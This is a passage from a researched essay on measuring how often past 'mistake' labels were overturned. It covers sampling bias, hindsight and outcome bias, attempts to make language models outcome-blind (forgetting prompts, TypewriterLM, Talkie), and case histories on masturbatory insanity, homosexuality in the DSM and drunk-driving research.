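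The larger search also brought in items that are hardly theories. "Polar bond", "oxidation" and "enzyme" all count among the 32 successes, and each one lowers the apparent failure rate. The sorting is debatable too. Mizrahi put jumping genes (stretches of DNA that move around the genome) among the debated items, although they are standard biology. He classed the multiverse as debated in this sample but as current in another sample in the same article, drawn from physics journals published since 1983. A tally of mistake labels would face the same difficulties. If "people should not eat poisonous mushrooms" counts as a label, a researcher could make the overturned share as small as they liked by adding similar labels.

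### One field at a time

Ruhmkorff concludes that if the history of science supports any pessimism, it is about particular fields and methods. He takes as his model a follow-up of highly cited medical studies, which began with a fixed set of claims and checked them against later research. Such a study counts published findings, which are easier to count than theories, and covers a short period in which methods changed little. It can also look for causes of error, such as small samples. A known cause is a better reason to expect the same error elsewhere than a failure rate alone.

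For fields without a database, he suggests surveying historians about which theories scientists accepted, how long and how widely they accepted them, what methods they used to arrive at them, and when, if ever, a refutation became accepted. He would also include theories that still stand, which raises the problem of *censoring*, where observation of a case ends before anyone could have overturned it. Medical statisticians handle this in survival studies by counting the years observed so far for a patient who is alive at the end. Similarly, a label from 1990 that still stood in 2020 would count as having lasted at least thirty years, but not as vindicated.

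Ruhmkorff denies that any number of such local results would justify distrust of science in general, since the methods used to check the others would have to be reliable. For mistake labels, the local approach has a more practical advantage. Infant feeding and gambling may have very different records, and an average of the two would be of little use to a value learner advising someone about gambling. But each field offers fewer cases, so each rate is less certain.

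### Whether a past success rate can stand in for a base rate

Philosophers have recently argued over whether an error rate for one field, if someone did establish one, would apply to the next case. Nyström (2025) reviews and joins the debate in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*. It began in 2000, when Colin Howson objected that the argument for realism ignores the base rate of true theories. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2018 that realists can estimate the base rate indirectly, by counting how often theories in a field predict successfully.

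They argue that if 60% of the theories tested in a field succeeded, and a false theory has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, then at least 55% of the theories must be true. This is because false theories that succeeded can make up at most 5% of the total. More generally, if *P*(*S*) is the chance that a theory succeeds, and a false theory's chance of success is at most *k*, then the chance that a theory is true is at least *P*(*S*) − *k*.

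One of Florian Boge's two objections in 2020 was to ask why the success of other theories should be evidence about a new one just because it has the same subject. He argued that if some weather forecasters in ancient Greece did fairly well, we need not expect much from a new forecaster about whom we know nothing else. Nyström answers that if we really know nothing else, we have to treat the new forecaster as a random pick from the group and use our estimate of the group's success rate, so anyone who expects the newcomer to do worse needs to give a reason.

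Boge also pointed out that successful theories often contradict one another. If the theories in a field fall into four mutually incompatible groups, at most one group can be true. He argued that a given theory then has at most a one in four chance of being true, which conflicts with the 55%. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but thinks Boge has blamed the wrong assumption. If many incompatible theories succeed, then false theories must succeed more than 5% of the time, and the past success rate can still be a good guide to future success.

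Nyström's answers look logically correct to me, but anyone who wants to use the method on labels still has much to work out.

For judgments that a behaviour was a mistake, the counterpart of predictive success would be surviving a serious re-examination. Suppose 80% of re-examined judgments survive, and a wrong judgment has a 20% chance of surviving. Then at least 75% of the re-examined judgments are right. But if the examiners share the old prejudices, so that a wrong judgment has a 70% chance of surviving, the same survival rate implies only that at least a third are right.

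It is also harder to defend treating a label as a random pick, because we nearly always know something more about it, such as the evidence behind it. James I condemned smoking partly because of its smell, whereas Doll and Hill based their judgment on counts of patients. Nyström places the burden of proof on whoever says that a new case differs from the old ones, and for labels that burden is often easy to meet.

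### Which labels people remember

*Survivorship bias*, the error of counting only the cases that were recorded or remembered, affects lists of mistaken labels at least as badly as lists of mistaken theories. An overturned label often has victims, campaigners and a date on which a law or a manual changed, so it makes a good story. A vindicated label tends to become common sense. Few people would think to list "don't drink water from beside the privy" as a contested judgment that later evidence supported. Smoking is an exception, probably because the fight over it was so long and recent. Trivial labels may vanish altogether. If a village once thought it unhealthy to wash one's hair in winter, there may be no record of the belief or of whether it was right.

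Suppose a society labelled 200 behaviours as mistakes, and 20 of those labels, or 10%, were later overturned. Suppose also that people remember half of the overturned labels and one in twenty of the other 180, which makes them ten times as likely to remember an overturned label as any other. They would remember 10 overturned labels and 9 others, so about 53% of the labels on their list would be overturned ones. Estimating the rate from that list would give a figure more than five times too high, even though every entry is accurate.

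The result depends heavily on how lopsided memory is:

| Chance of remembering an overturned label, compared with any other | Overturned share of the remembered list, if the true share is 10% |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% |
| Equal | 10% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 53% |
| 30 times | 77% |

In general, the odds on the remembered list equal the true odds multiplied by this ratio. In the example, the true odds are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9, and multiplying by ten gives 10 to 9. If we know the ratio, we can divide by it to recover the true rate. Without knowing the ratio, we can't tell whether a list that is 53% overturned reflects a true rate of 10% or 53%. A longer list doesn't help, because the extra entries are remembered with the same bias.

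Selection can also hide failures, as in the top row of the table. Laudan complained of "whiggish" histories of science, which recount only the past theories that resemble current ones. A modern health textbook would have the same effect if it mentioned only its predecessors' correct warnings. The true rate of overturned labels may therefore be higher or lower than a given list suggests, depending on who compiled the list and why.

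### Where a fair sample could come from

A *sampling frame* is the list from which a researcher draws a sample. For mistake labels, the list should date from before anyone knew whether the labels would be upheld or overturned, so that the outcome can't affect which labels it includes. Mizrahi's method would be much more informative if applied to a physics dictionary from 1880.

Old advice manuals are probably the closest match to the subject, since their authors told ordinary readers what not to do. A researcher could take a catalogue of the manuals published in 1900, pick books and then pages at random, and copy out every statement on those pages that a behaviour is foolish or harmful. Adjudicators would check whether the statements were true only after they had all been collected. A catalogue made at the time is a better source than a library's present shelves, because librarians and collectors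 may have kept the books that were right, or the ones that are funny. One manual by someone like John Harvey Kellogg could supply dozens of claims, so it makes sense to take a few from each of many authors. Popular manuals might also deserve more weight than obscure ones, since a mistake label has to be widely shared to count.

Textbooks of medicine and hygiene are a better record of what teachers agreed on, though they leave out much of what ordinary people believed. Statutes are easier to list completely, and each has a date. But legislators ban things for reasons other than harm, and old laws can stay on the books after most people have stopped believing in them. A researcher should also sample from several years, because Washington State's ban on cigarettes would have appeared in a sample of its laws from 1910 but not in one from 1900. Diagnostic manuals, which list the conditions that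 psychiatrists regard as disorders, are another dated record.

Ruhmkorff's survey of historians could supply the judgments once the sample exists. It would be better to give each historian a random set of claims from the frame, because historians who chose their own cases would probably name the memorable ones. With 200 independent claims and a true rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. In practice it would be wider, because writers of manuals copied from one another.

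None of these sampling frames includes judgments that people only spoke aloud. Neighbours' disapproval probably influenced more behaviour than any manual did, but most of it was never recorded. An error rate calculated from printed advice therefore applies only to judgments that someone thought worth printing. A machine that learns from everyday conversation would rely on a different and perhaps less careful kind of judgment.

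## Experiments on hindsight and judges who do not know the outcome

Even if past judgments that a behaviour was a mistake are sampled fairly, someone has to decide which were right, and anyone deciding today already knows the outcomes of many of the disputes. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called *hindsight bias*, since the 1970s.

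### A war in Nepal with four endings

The classic experiment is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a paper from 1975. Students in Israel read about 150 words on a real but obscure event, such as the war that the British in India began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying how the war ended, and each group got a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. These are the averages for one set of students, with 20 in each group:

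| Ending | Estimate by students who heard no ending | Estimate by students who heard this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Only one of the endings was true, so the students can't all have been recognising what the passage really implied. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who had read of a British victory rated this fact 5.8, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1.

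Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about such wars, so a higher estimate isn't necessarily an error. Two further experiments show the error more clearly. Fischhoff asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told it. Other students guessed how people who didn't know the ending had answered, and hearing an ending raised those guesses by 8.7 points. An adjudicator reading a hygiene manual from 1900 has much the same task as these students.

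### Judging a decision by its result

Thinking that the truth was foreseeable is a different error from thinking that the people who missed it were careless. Baron and Hershey showed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) that a judge can wrongly call a decision careless even when the judge knows the odds. Twenty American students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but the operation killed 8% of patients. His physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

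The students knew about the 8% risk in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the decision from his death. Across seven pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The students who were asked thought that results should not count, but they counted them anyway. Baron and Hershey called this *outcome bias*. They tested only 20 students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the effect again with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023).

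Baron and Hershey allowed one exception, that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Nobody today knows everything that a doctor in 1900 had read or seen, so the failure of that doctor's advice is weak evidence of carelessness. It is much weaker evidence if the advice was overturned by a study that no one could have carried out in 1900.

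### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 results from 95 studies. On average, people who knew the outcome gave estimates 0.39 standard deviations higher than people who didn't. If the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. In an earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, and called the effect small. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, cited the 0.39 and called the effect large.

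FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original experiments. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. The general effect seems secure because so many studies have found it, although 83 of the 95 studies in the 2004 analysis were published, and journals tend to prefer positive results. The 10.8 points came from four stories and a few hundred students, so it would be a mistake to correct an adjudicator's estimates by subtracting that amount.

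Telling people to ignore the outcome does very little. In Fischhoff's experiment it reduced the effect from 10.8 points to 9.2, which could easily be chance. A more promising remedy is to "consider the opposite", or imagine how things could have turned out differently. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* reports that the size of the bias depends on how easily the known outcome and its alternatives come to mind. The remedy therefore probably works best when alternatives are easy to imagine. When they are hard to imagine, it may backfire, because a judge who struggles to think of any may decide that the outcome was inevitable. This is a problem for the best-known labels, since few people today can easily imagine the studies finding cigarettes harmless.

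### What each error does to a count

A simple tally of true and false claims is safe from outcome bias, though not necessarily from hindsight bias. Whether cigarettes cause cancer doesn't depend on what anyone could have foreseen in 1900, and outcome bias distorts only the blame. People who applied a label that was later overturned may look more careless than they were, but the label is false either way.

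Hindsight bias can distort the count, because many old claims are vague and adjudicators must interpret them. James I called smoking dangerous to the lungs. He was thinking of soot and bodily humours, but to a reader who knows about lung cancer, his claim looks like a prediction of it. An adjudicator might therefore count a claim as vindicated when someone who didn't know the outcome would have called it too vague to test.

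The bias can also affect which labels get onto the list, because a mistake label has to be widely shared to be included. Fischhoff's students overestimated how likely the reported ending had seemed to people who hadn't heard it. An adjudicator who makes the same error about a false label will assume that sensible people doubted it at the time, and may exclude it as a fringe view. If 20 of 100 labels are false and the adjudicator excludes 5 of the false ones, the measured rate falls from 20% to about 16%.

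Outcome bias affects overturn rates once someone sorts the labels by how carefully people made them. Sorting would let a value learner give the careful labels more weight. Suppose that 50 labels came from careful work and 50 from careless work, and that 10 in each group were overturned. The true overturn rate is 20% in both groups, so care made no difference. If an adjudicator who knows the results marks 5 of the overturned careful labels as careless, the careful group has 5 overturned labels out of 45, or 11%, and the careless group has 15 out of 55, or 27%, which makes care seem to cut the overturn rate by more than half.

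Hindsight bias also affects how people use the rate at which past judgments were overturned. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, Fischhoff describes the bias as a form of overconfidence that could make the past look free of surprises and leave people exposed to many surprises in the future. If every overturned judgment looks obviously wrong in retrospect, people may think today's judgments are less likely to be overturned than they are, given the record, because today's don't look obviously wrong.

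### Keeping the outcome from the judge

One solution is to split the adjudicator's job between two judges. The first sees only the evidence that existed when people applied the label, and estimates how likely the claim was on that evidence. This is *outcome-blind adjudication*. The second uses today's evidence to decide whether the claim was true. Comparing their answers lets a researcher identify labels that were reasonable but false, and labels that were true but badly argued, like much of James I's case against tobacco.

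People can judge a label without hindsight only if they don't know whether it was later vindicated or overturned. Fischhoff chose obscure events for that reason, but no adjudicator today could read a file on cigarettes without knowing the outcome. Disguising the subject might not be enough. *HindsightBench* (2026), which audits language models for hindsight, cites evidence that models still benefit from knowing later events after researchers remove identifying names. Language models do have one advantage over human judges, because developers can choose what the models read.

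### Telling a current model to forget

The easiest approach is to tell an ordinary chatbot to forget everything after a certain date. In a typical prompt, reproduced in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), the user tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned about anything later.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts of this kind on three models. When a question was directly about something that had changed, such as who the US president was, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They did so only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model with a supposed cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them. Outcome-blind adjudication depends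 on this indirect kind of forgetting. To judge how convincing a medical report from 1912 was, a model has to ignore everything it knows about later studies.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured the leak by the accuracy of the answers. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models had probably seen the answers to some questions, because the events happened before their training data ended, but they couldn't have seen the answers to the rest, which were about later events. A fully effective instruction would have made the models equally accurate on both sets, but this one closed only 48% of the gap.

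The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model whose training data covered that period scored 0.136. The model whose data ended in September 2024 scored 0.204, although it did slightly better on questions that were new to both.

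The leak also varied by subject. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage. Famous overturned labels have also been widely covered, so they may be among the hardest for a model to set aside.

A researcher can't detect the leak by reading the model's reasoning. Models trained to reason at length leaked more than the others, yet 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention later events. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* had found that reasoning models were better at indirect forgetting, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time. Both results may be right. A reasoning model can work out what someone in 2018 would have said about the Olympics by identifying which fact to leave out. But the model still contains that fact, which can influence a looser judgment, such as how likely something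 seemed.

### Models that have read only old text

A more thorough approach is to train a model from scratch on text from before a cutoff date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one called TypewriterLM. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, built a larger one with a cutoff at the end of 1930. Luo and colleagues tested both on historical events from 1700 to 2025:

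| | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | English, 1700–1913 | English, before 1931 |
| Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | 7.24 billion | 13 billion |
| Events before the cutoff recalled with the right year | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Events after the cutoff recalled at least in part | 0.6% | 0.9% |

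The cutoffs are well suited to the history of smoking. TypewriterLM's cutoff falls in the middle of the American campaign against cigarettes, and Talkie's falls twenty years before Doll and Hill's study.

Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and records of London criminal trials. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. To keep modern language out when teaching the model to answer questions, they required every answer in the training examples to use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

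Talkie's training data included newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases as well as books. It learned to converse partly from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, and then from a current Claude model's grades of its answers. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this grading inevitably introduced modern habits. After it, a smaller version of Talkie answered in listicles.

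Later knowledge also enters through the training text. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. TypewriterLM produced facts about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to library catalogues, which sometimes date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) reports worse trouble with a Chinese model whose training text was meant to stop at 1840. The first attempt dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Even after extensive repairs, Liu found at least four whole books from after 1840, and tests on the model had revealed none of them.

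The low leakage figures in the table are therefore only partly reassuring. A model that recalls 6% of the events it should know about would probably recall few that it shouldn't know about, even if they were in its training text. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values are harder to detect than later events. For example, a modern editor's preface apologizing for a book's views on women might change how a model judges those views without mentioning any datable event.

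### How well these models represent the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One kind of test compared the probability a model gave to the authentic answer with the probability it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie came first among the seven models tested this way. On questions that called for a short passage in a given writer's style, it ranked the authentic answer above the alternatives 25% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary open model more than five times its size.

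When the models had to write their own answers, the newest commercial models were far ahead. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on writing tasks and Talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. But the commercial models tended to caricature the period, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women, so they might also overstate how much Victorians condemned. Underwood and colleagues think that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from modern models that reflect on their own answers. Such a chatbot could be useful to students, but it couldn't serve as an outcome-blind judge, however well it imitated the period, because its training data would include the outcome.

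The same problem affects the models in *ProgressGym*. Its 38 gigabytes of text date from 1221 to 2022, and it has two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. All 18 started as Llama 3, a modern model, which the researchers then trained further on text from one century. The models for the 1600s had therefore already been trained on a large amount of modern text.

These models were meant for studying how values change. The researchers score each one on 19 dimensions of value, using thousands of moral questions. They then set three tasks for AI training methods: to keep up with values as they change from century to century, to predict the next changes, and to avoid holding back change when people and machines influence each other. The prediction task gives higher scores for being closer to the values of later centuries. This assumes that later values are better, so the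 task can't be used to check whether people were right to overturn a label.

### What an outcome-blind model could tell us

Every model trained on old text learns from people who could write and whose work reached a library. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. People whose behaviour was labelled a mistake probably wrote few of the books. TypewriterLM's sources are also mainly American and British. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had volunteers talk to Talkie in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), and they warn that such conversations don't establish what people of the time believed.

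Even a perfect model of 1930 couldn't be used to establish whether a label was true. Its output might well be that moderate smoking is harmless, as most physicians thought in the 1930s. That would suggest the opinion was normal and perhaps reasonable at the time. To find out whether it was true, an adjudicator needs the studies from 1950 onwards, which must be kept out of the model.

It is also hard to tell whether such a model's verdict reflects the evidence or just the opinions in its training text. If most books of the time described a habit as harmful, the model will probably rate that label as reasonable, however weak the evidence was. A researcher could remove every text that discusses the habit, train the model on the rest, and then give it the evidence without anyone's conclusions. But this would work only if the model were good at weighing evidence, and current ones are not. On a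 set of difficult grade-school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM got 28% right and Talkie 36%.

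## Case histories: labels driven by evidence and labels driven by morals

A value learner that could tell the two kinds of judgment apart might give more weight to one like Doll and Hill's, which rested on counts of patients, than to one like James I's, which rested partly on the smell of tobacco.

An *evidence-driven label* rests mainly on observed consequences, and its supporters would have dropped it if those consequences had not appeared. A *moralistic label* rests mainly on disapproval, and its supporters add claims of harm to back it up. Most people would guess that moralistic labels are overturned more often.

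Coders who know the outcomes could easily confirm that guess by mistake. For example, anyone who knows that psychiatrists stopped classing homosexuality as a disorder will readily see prejudice in the psychiatrists of 1952. The definitions don't prevent this, because nobody can observe what a label's supporters would have done if the evidence had been different. A fair test must rely on indirect signs that were visible at the time.

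### Masturbation as a cause of insanity

Christians in Europe had condemned masturbation for centuries, but hardly anyone claimed that it damaged the body until the eighteenth century. Physicians who followed the older theory of the humours worried more about fluids that stayed in the body and went bad. Zachar and Kendler (2023), in *Masturbatory insanity*, trace the change to *Onania*, an anonymous English book of 1716 that blamed the habit for epilepsy, consumption and death. By the fourth edition, one of the bookshops that sold the book also sold medicines for some of these complaints.

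In 1760 Samuel Tissot, a respected Swiss physician, proposed a mechanism for the claim that masturbation damages health. He held that semen was an essential fluid that gave the body vigour, and that the body could not replace what it lost. Eunuchs seemed to contradict this, since they have no semen and don't waste away. Tissot answered that their bodies had never had the benefits of semen and so were not harmed by its absence. He also thought that constantly thinking about masturbation tired the brain, and that people with weak inherited constitutions suffered most.

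Asylum doctors later came to see insanity as the main danger of masturbation. In 1863 David Skae, who ran the Royal Edinburgh Asylum, sorted mental illness into 25 natural groups, one of which was the mania of masturbation. In his account, it began in youth with shy habits, went on to suspicion, dread and suicidal feelings, and could end in dementia. Skae and his colleague Thomas Clouston thought that many patients would recover with early treatment. They and other physicians knew that the habit was common and did most people no lasting damage, and they blamed insanity only on excess that the patient could no longer control.

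Doctors who blamed masturbation for insanity drew their evidence from asylum patients. William Ellis wrote in 1838 that he would like to take young people on his asylum rounds to show them what awaited them. But a doctor who sees only patients can't tell whether a habit is more common among them than among everyone else. If nine in ten young men masturbate, about nine in ten young male patients will have done so too, even if the habit has nothing to do with their illness. The surgeon John Hunter had made a similar point in 1786 about impotence, which he thought "by far too rare to originate from a practice so general". Others argued that masturbation was a symptom of insanity, not a cause.

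*Masturbatory insanity* (Hare, 1962) is the classic history of the idea. Hare thought that the idea lasted because doctors were conservative, reasoned badly and enjoyed being able to explain mysterious illnesses, and that it declined partly because they came to accept the rational arguments against it. Zachar and Kendler doubt this account of the decline. They think doctors had already switched to a rival diagnosis, hebephrenia, which was later absorbed into schizophrenia. Hebephrenia also began in adolescence and could end in dementia, and a doctor could diagnose it whether or not he blamed masturbation. They suggest that doctors came to diagnose the milder cases as neurasthenia, or nervous exhaustion, but they call this part speculative. The closest they found to direct evidence was a report by Anton Chekhov, who was a medical student in 1883 when he blamed a man's nervous trouble on masturbation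 but diagnosed neurasthenia because the man had not gone insane.

So the diagnosis faded while many people still believed the causal claim. Schoolboys in Canterbury in the 1920s got the impression that masturbation could lead to epilepsy and death. A tally should therefore list the diagnosis and the claim separately. The diagnosis mostly went out of use, which is not a refutation. Almost any adjudicator would now count the claim that masturbation causes insanity as overturned, though it would be hard to say in which year that happened.

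The language of the time is mixed, so it doesn't settle whether evidence or morals drove this label. Kellogg, who also campaigned against tobacco, wrote that a guilty boy "ought to be ashamed to look into the eyes of an honest dog". But Tissot said he was writing about a disorder and leaving the moral side alone, and George Drysdale wrote in 1861 that physicians should not reproach these patients. Clouston attacked the sellers of quack cures. Engelhardt (1974), in *The disease of masturbation*, used the case to argue that values enter into what doctors count as a disease. If he is right, a sincere, kind and careful doctor can still apply a moralistic label without noticing.

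### Homosexuality as a mental disorder

In 1886, the German psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing described homosexuality as a degenerative disease. Freud disagreed, writing late in life that "it cannot be classified as an illness" (quoted in Drescher, 2015, *Out of DSM*). After Freud died in 1939, most American psychoanalysts preferred Sandor Rado's theory that homosexuality was a phobic avoidance of the other sex caused by inadequate parenting.

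The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's (APA) *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second edition, in 1968, listed it as a "sexual deviation". Psychiatrists broadly shared this judgment. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) reports that the APA sent drafts of the first manual to 520 psychiatrists and received 241 replies. Robert Spitzer, who later wrote the proposal to remove the diagnosis, recalled in Columbia Magazine that he and nearly everyone else in the field "took it for granted" that homosexuality was a severe illness.

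As with masturbation, the evidence about homosexuality came mostly from patients, and some came from prisoners. In 1962, Irving Bieber and colleagues published a comparison of 106 homosexual and 100 heterosexual men. But all the men were in psychoanalysis, and the analysts who described them knew which men were homosexual.

Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist in Los Angeles, had already done a better study. In *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), she tested the opinion, then standard among psychiatrists, that homosexual behaviour persisting in an adult is a symptom of "a severe emotional disorder". The Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, helped her find 30 homosexual men who were not in therapy. She matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, IQ and education. All 60 took the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Clinicians at the time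 used it to diagnose homosexuality.

Two Rorschach experts rated every man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted) without knowing his group. One rated 22 of the 30 homosexual men and 23 of the 30 heterosexual men as average or better, and the other rated 22 and 19. Hooker then gave them the records in matched pairs and asked them to pick out the homosexual man. One expert picked correctly in 17 of the 30 pairs and the other in 18. Tossing a coin would give at least 18 correct picks about 18% of the time. A third expert rated stories that the men made up about pictures. The stories often revealed which men were homosexual, and he remarked of one man, "If you want proof that a homosexual can be normal, this record does it." His ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly either.

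Many critics objected that Hooker had recruited through homosexual organisations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hooker, Evelyn (1907–1996)*. She had also dropped five visibly disturbed men from each group. The study therefore can't show that the average homosexual man was as healthy as the average heterosexual man. But the standard opinion was about every homosexual adult, so a few dozen well-adjusted men are enough to contradict it, however they were recruited. A more serious worry is that inkblots may not measure adjustment. Hooker's two experts gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men. Still, psychiatrists who used the test to diagnose patients had weak grounds for rejecting it when its results contradicted their opinion.

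Most of them ignored the study. They also ignored or resented the surveys of Alfred Kinsey, who found that homosexual experience was far more common than clinicians believed. Gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The association gave them a panel, and at the 1972 meeting the psychiatrist John Fryer, disguised and billed as Dr. H Anonymous, described the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced from their colleagues.

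In his proposal, published in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), Spitzer argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or regularly go with some general impairment in social functioning. Many homosexual people were satisfied and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify. His opponents could reply that failing to function heterosexually was the impairment. Spitzer answered that if falling short of what society considers optimal were enough, the manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism and male chauvinism. He denied that removing the diagnosis meant calling homosexuality normal, or as valuable as heterosexuality. He also said that treatment could change the orientation of many who wanted to change, but Drescher writes that nobody had ever properly verified such cures.

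The trustees accepted the change in December 1973, with 13 in favour, two abstaining and four absent, as Time's *The sexes an instant cure* reported. Defenders of the diagnosis then petitioned for a vote of all members, which critics have often mocked as a way of settling science. Schmeck (1974), in *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals*, gives the result as 5,854 for the trustees, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions, so 58% of those who voted supported the change. The defenders later said that only a quarter of eligible members had voted, but Schmeck's figures imply that about half did.

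Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, compare psychiatry's decision to drop homosexuality as a diagnosis with the astronomers' vote on Pluto. In both cases a new definition ended the dispute. Psychiatrists who accepted both Spitzer's definition and the data on well-adjusted homosexual people could agree to drop the diagnosis while still disagreeing about whether homosexuality was desirable. Hooker's results had been in print for 16 years by then, but it took the protests to start a serious debate about them.

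The APA dropped the diagnosis of homosexuality in stages. It first introduced a new diagnosis, sexual orientation disturbance, for people who were troubled by their homosexuality, and gave it the old code number, 302.0. The manual's general description of sexual deviations still included sexual interest in anyone other than the opposite sex, though the APA added a footnote to explain that this no longer fitted. In 1980, the third edition replaced sexual orientation disturbance with "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a disorder, and the APA removed the ego-dystonic diagnosis in 1987.

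Evidence refuted the claim that homosexuality always goes with severe disturbance. Whether homosexuality was a disorder also depended on what "disorder" meant, and that was decided mostly by argument. Spitzer himself came close to saying so in 1981, when he argued in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* that the real issue was a value judgment about heterosexuality.

### Drunk driving and moralization

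In 1904 a journal editor received a report on 25 fatal crashes of "automobile wagons". Nineteen of the drivers had drunk alcohol within an hour of the crash, according to a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts. The report had the same flaw as the asylum doctors' evidence, because it left out how many drivers had been drinking and arrived safely.

Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University, who had invented a practical breath-testing device in 1954, led the study that supplied the comparison. *Alcohol and road accidents* (Allsop, 1966), a report published by TRL, a British transport laboratory, says the study compared drivers who had accidents in Grand Rapids, Michigan, between July 1962 and June 1963 with a control group of other drivers. The researchers chose the city because it had a steady population of 201,000 and several thousand accidents a year (Allsop, 1966). Drivers with 0.10% alcohol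 in their blood were six to seven times as likely to cause an accident as sober drivers, and at 0.15% the estimate was more than 25 times (The 60s at 50, *February 4 1964 drinking and driving*, 2014).

However, drivers with blood alcohol between 0.01% and 0.049% had a lower accident risk than those with almost none. This was probably because frequent drinkers were overrepresented in the group, not because alcohol made them safer. Frequent drinkers tend to have fewer accidents at any given alcohol level, perhaps because they are more used to alcohol. The study could not establish who was at fault in each accident, so the risk of *causing* one was an estimate. Kazenwadel and Vollrath later collected information on fault for all drivers in 4,615 German accidents. The US Department of Transportation found that the risk rose even more steeply for fatal single-vehicle crashes. At the midpoint of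 the 0.08% to 0.10% range, it was 11 times the sober risk for drivers aged 35 and over and 52 times for males aged 16 to 20.

The Grand Rapids results had only a modest effect on American opinion and policy at first. Many people still thought of crashes as chance events, or blamed accident-prone drivers. Americans condemned drunk driving much more harshly in the 1980s, after a drunk driver killed Candy Lightner's daughter and Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

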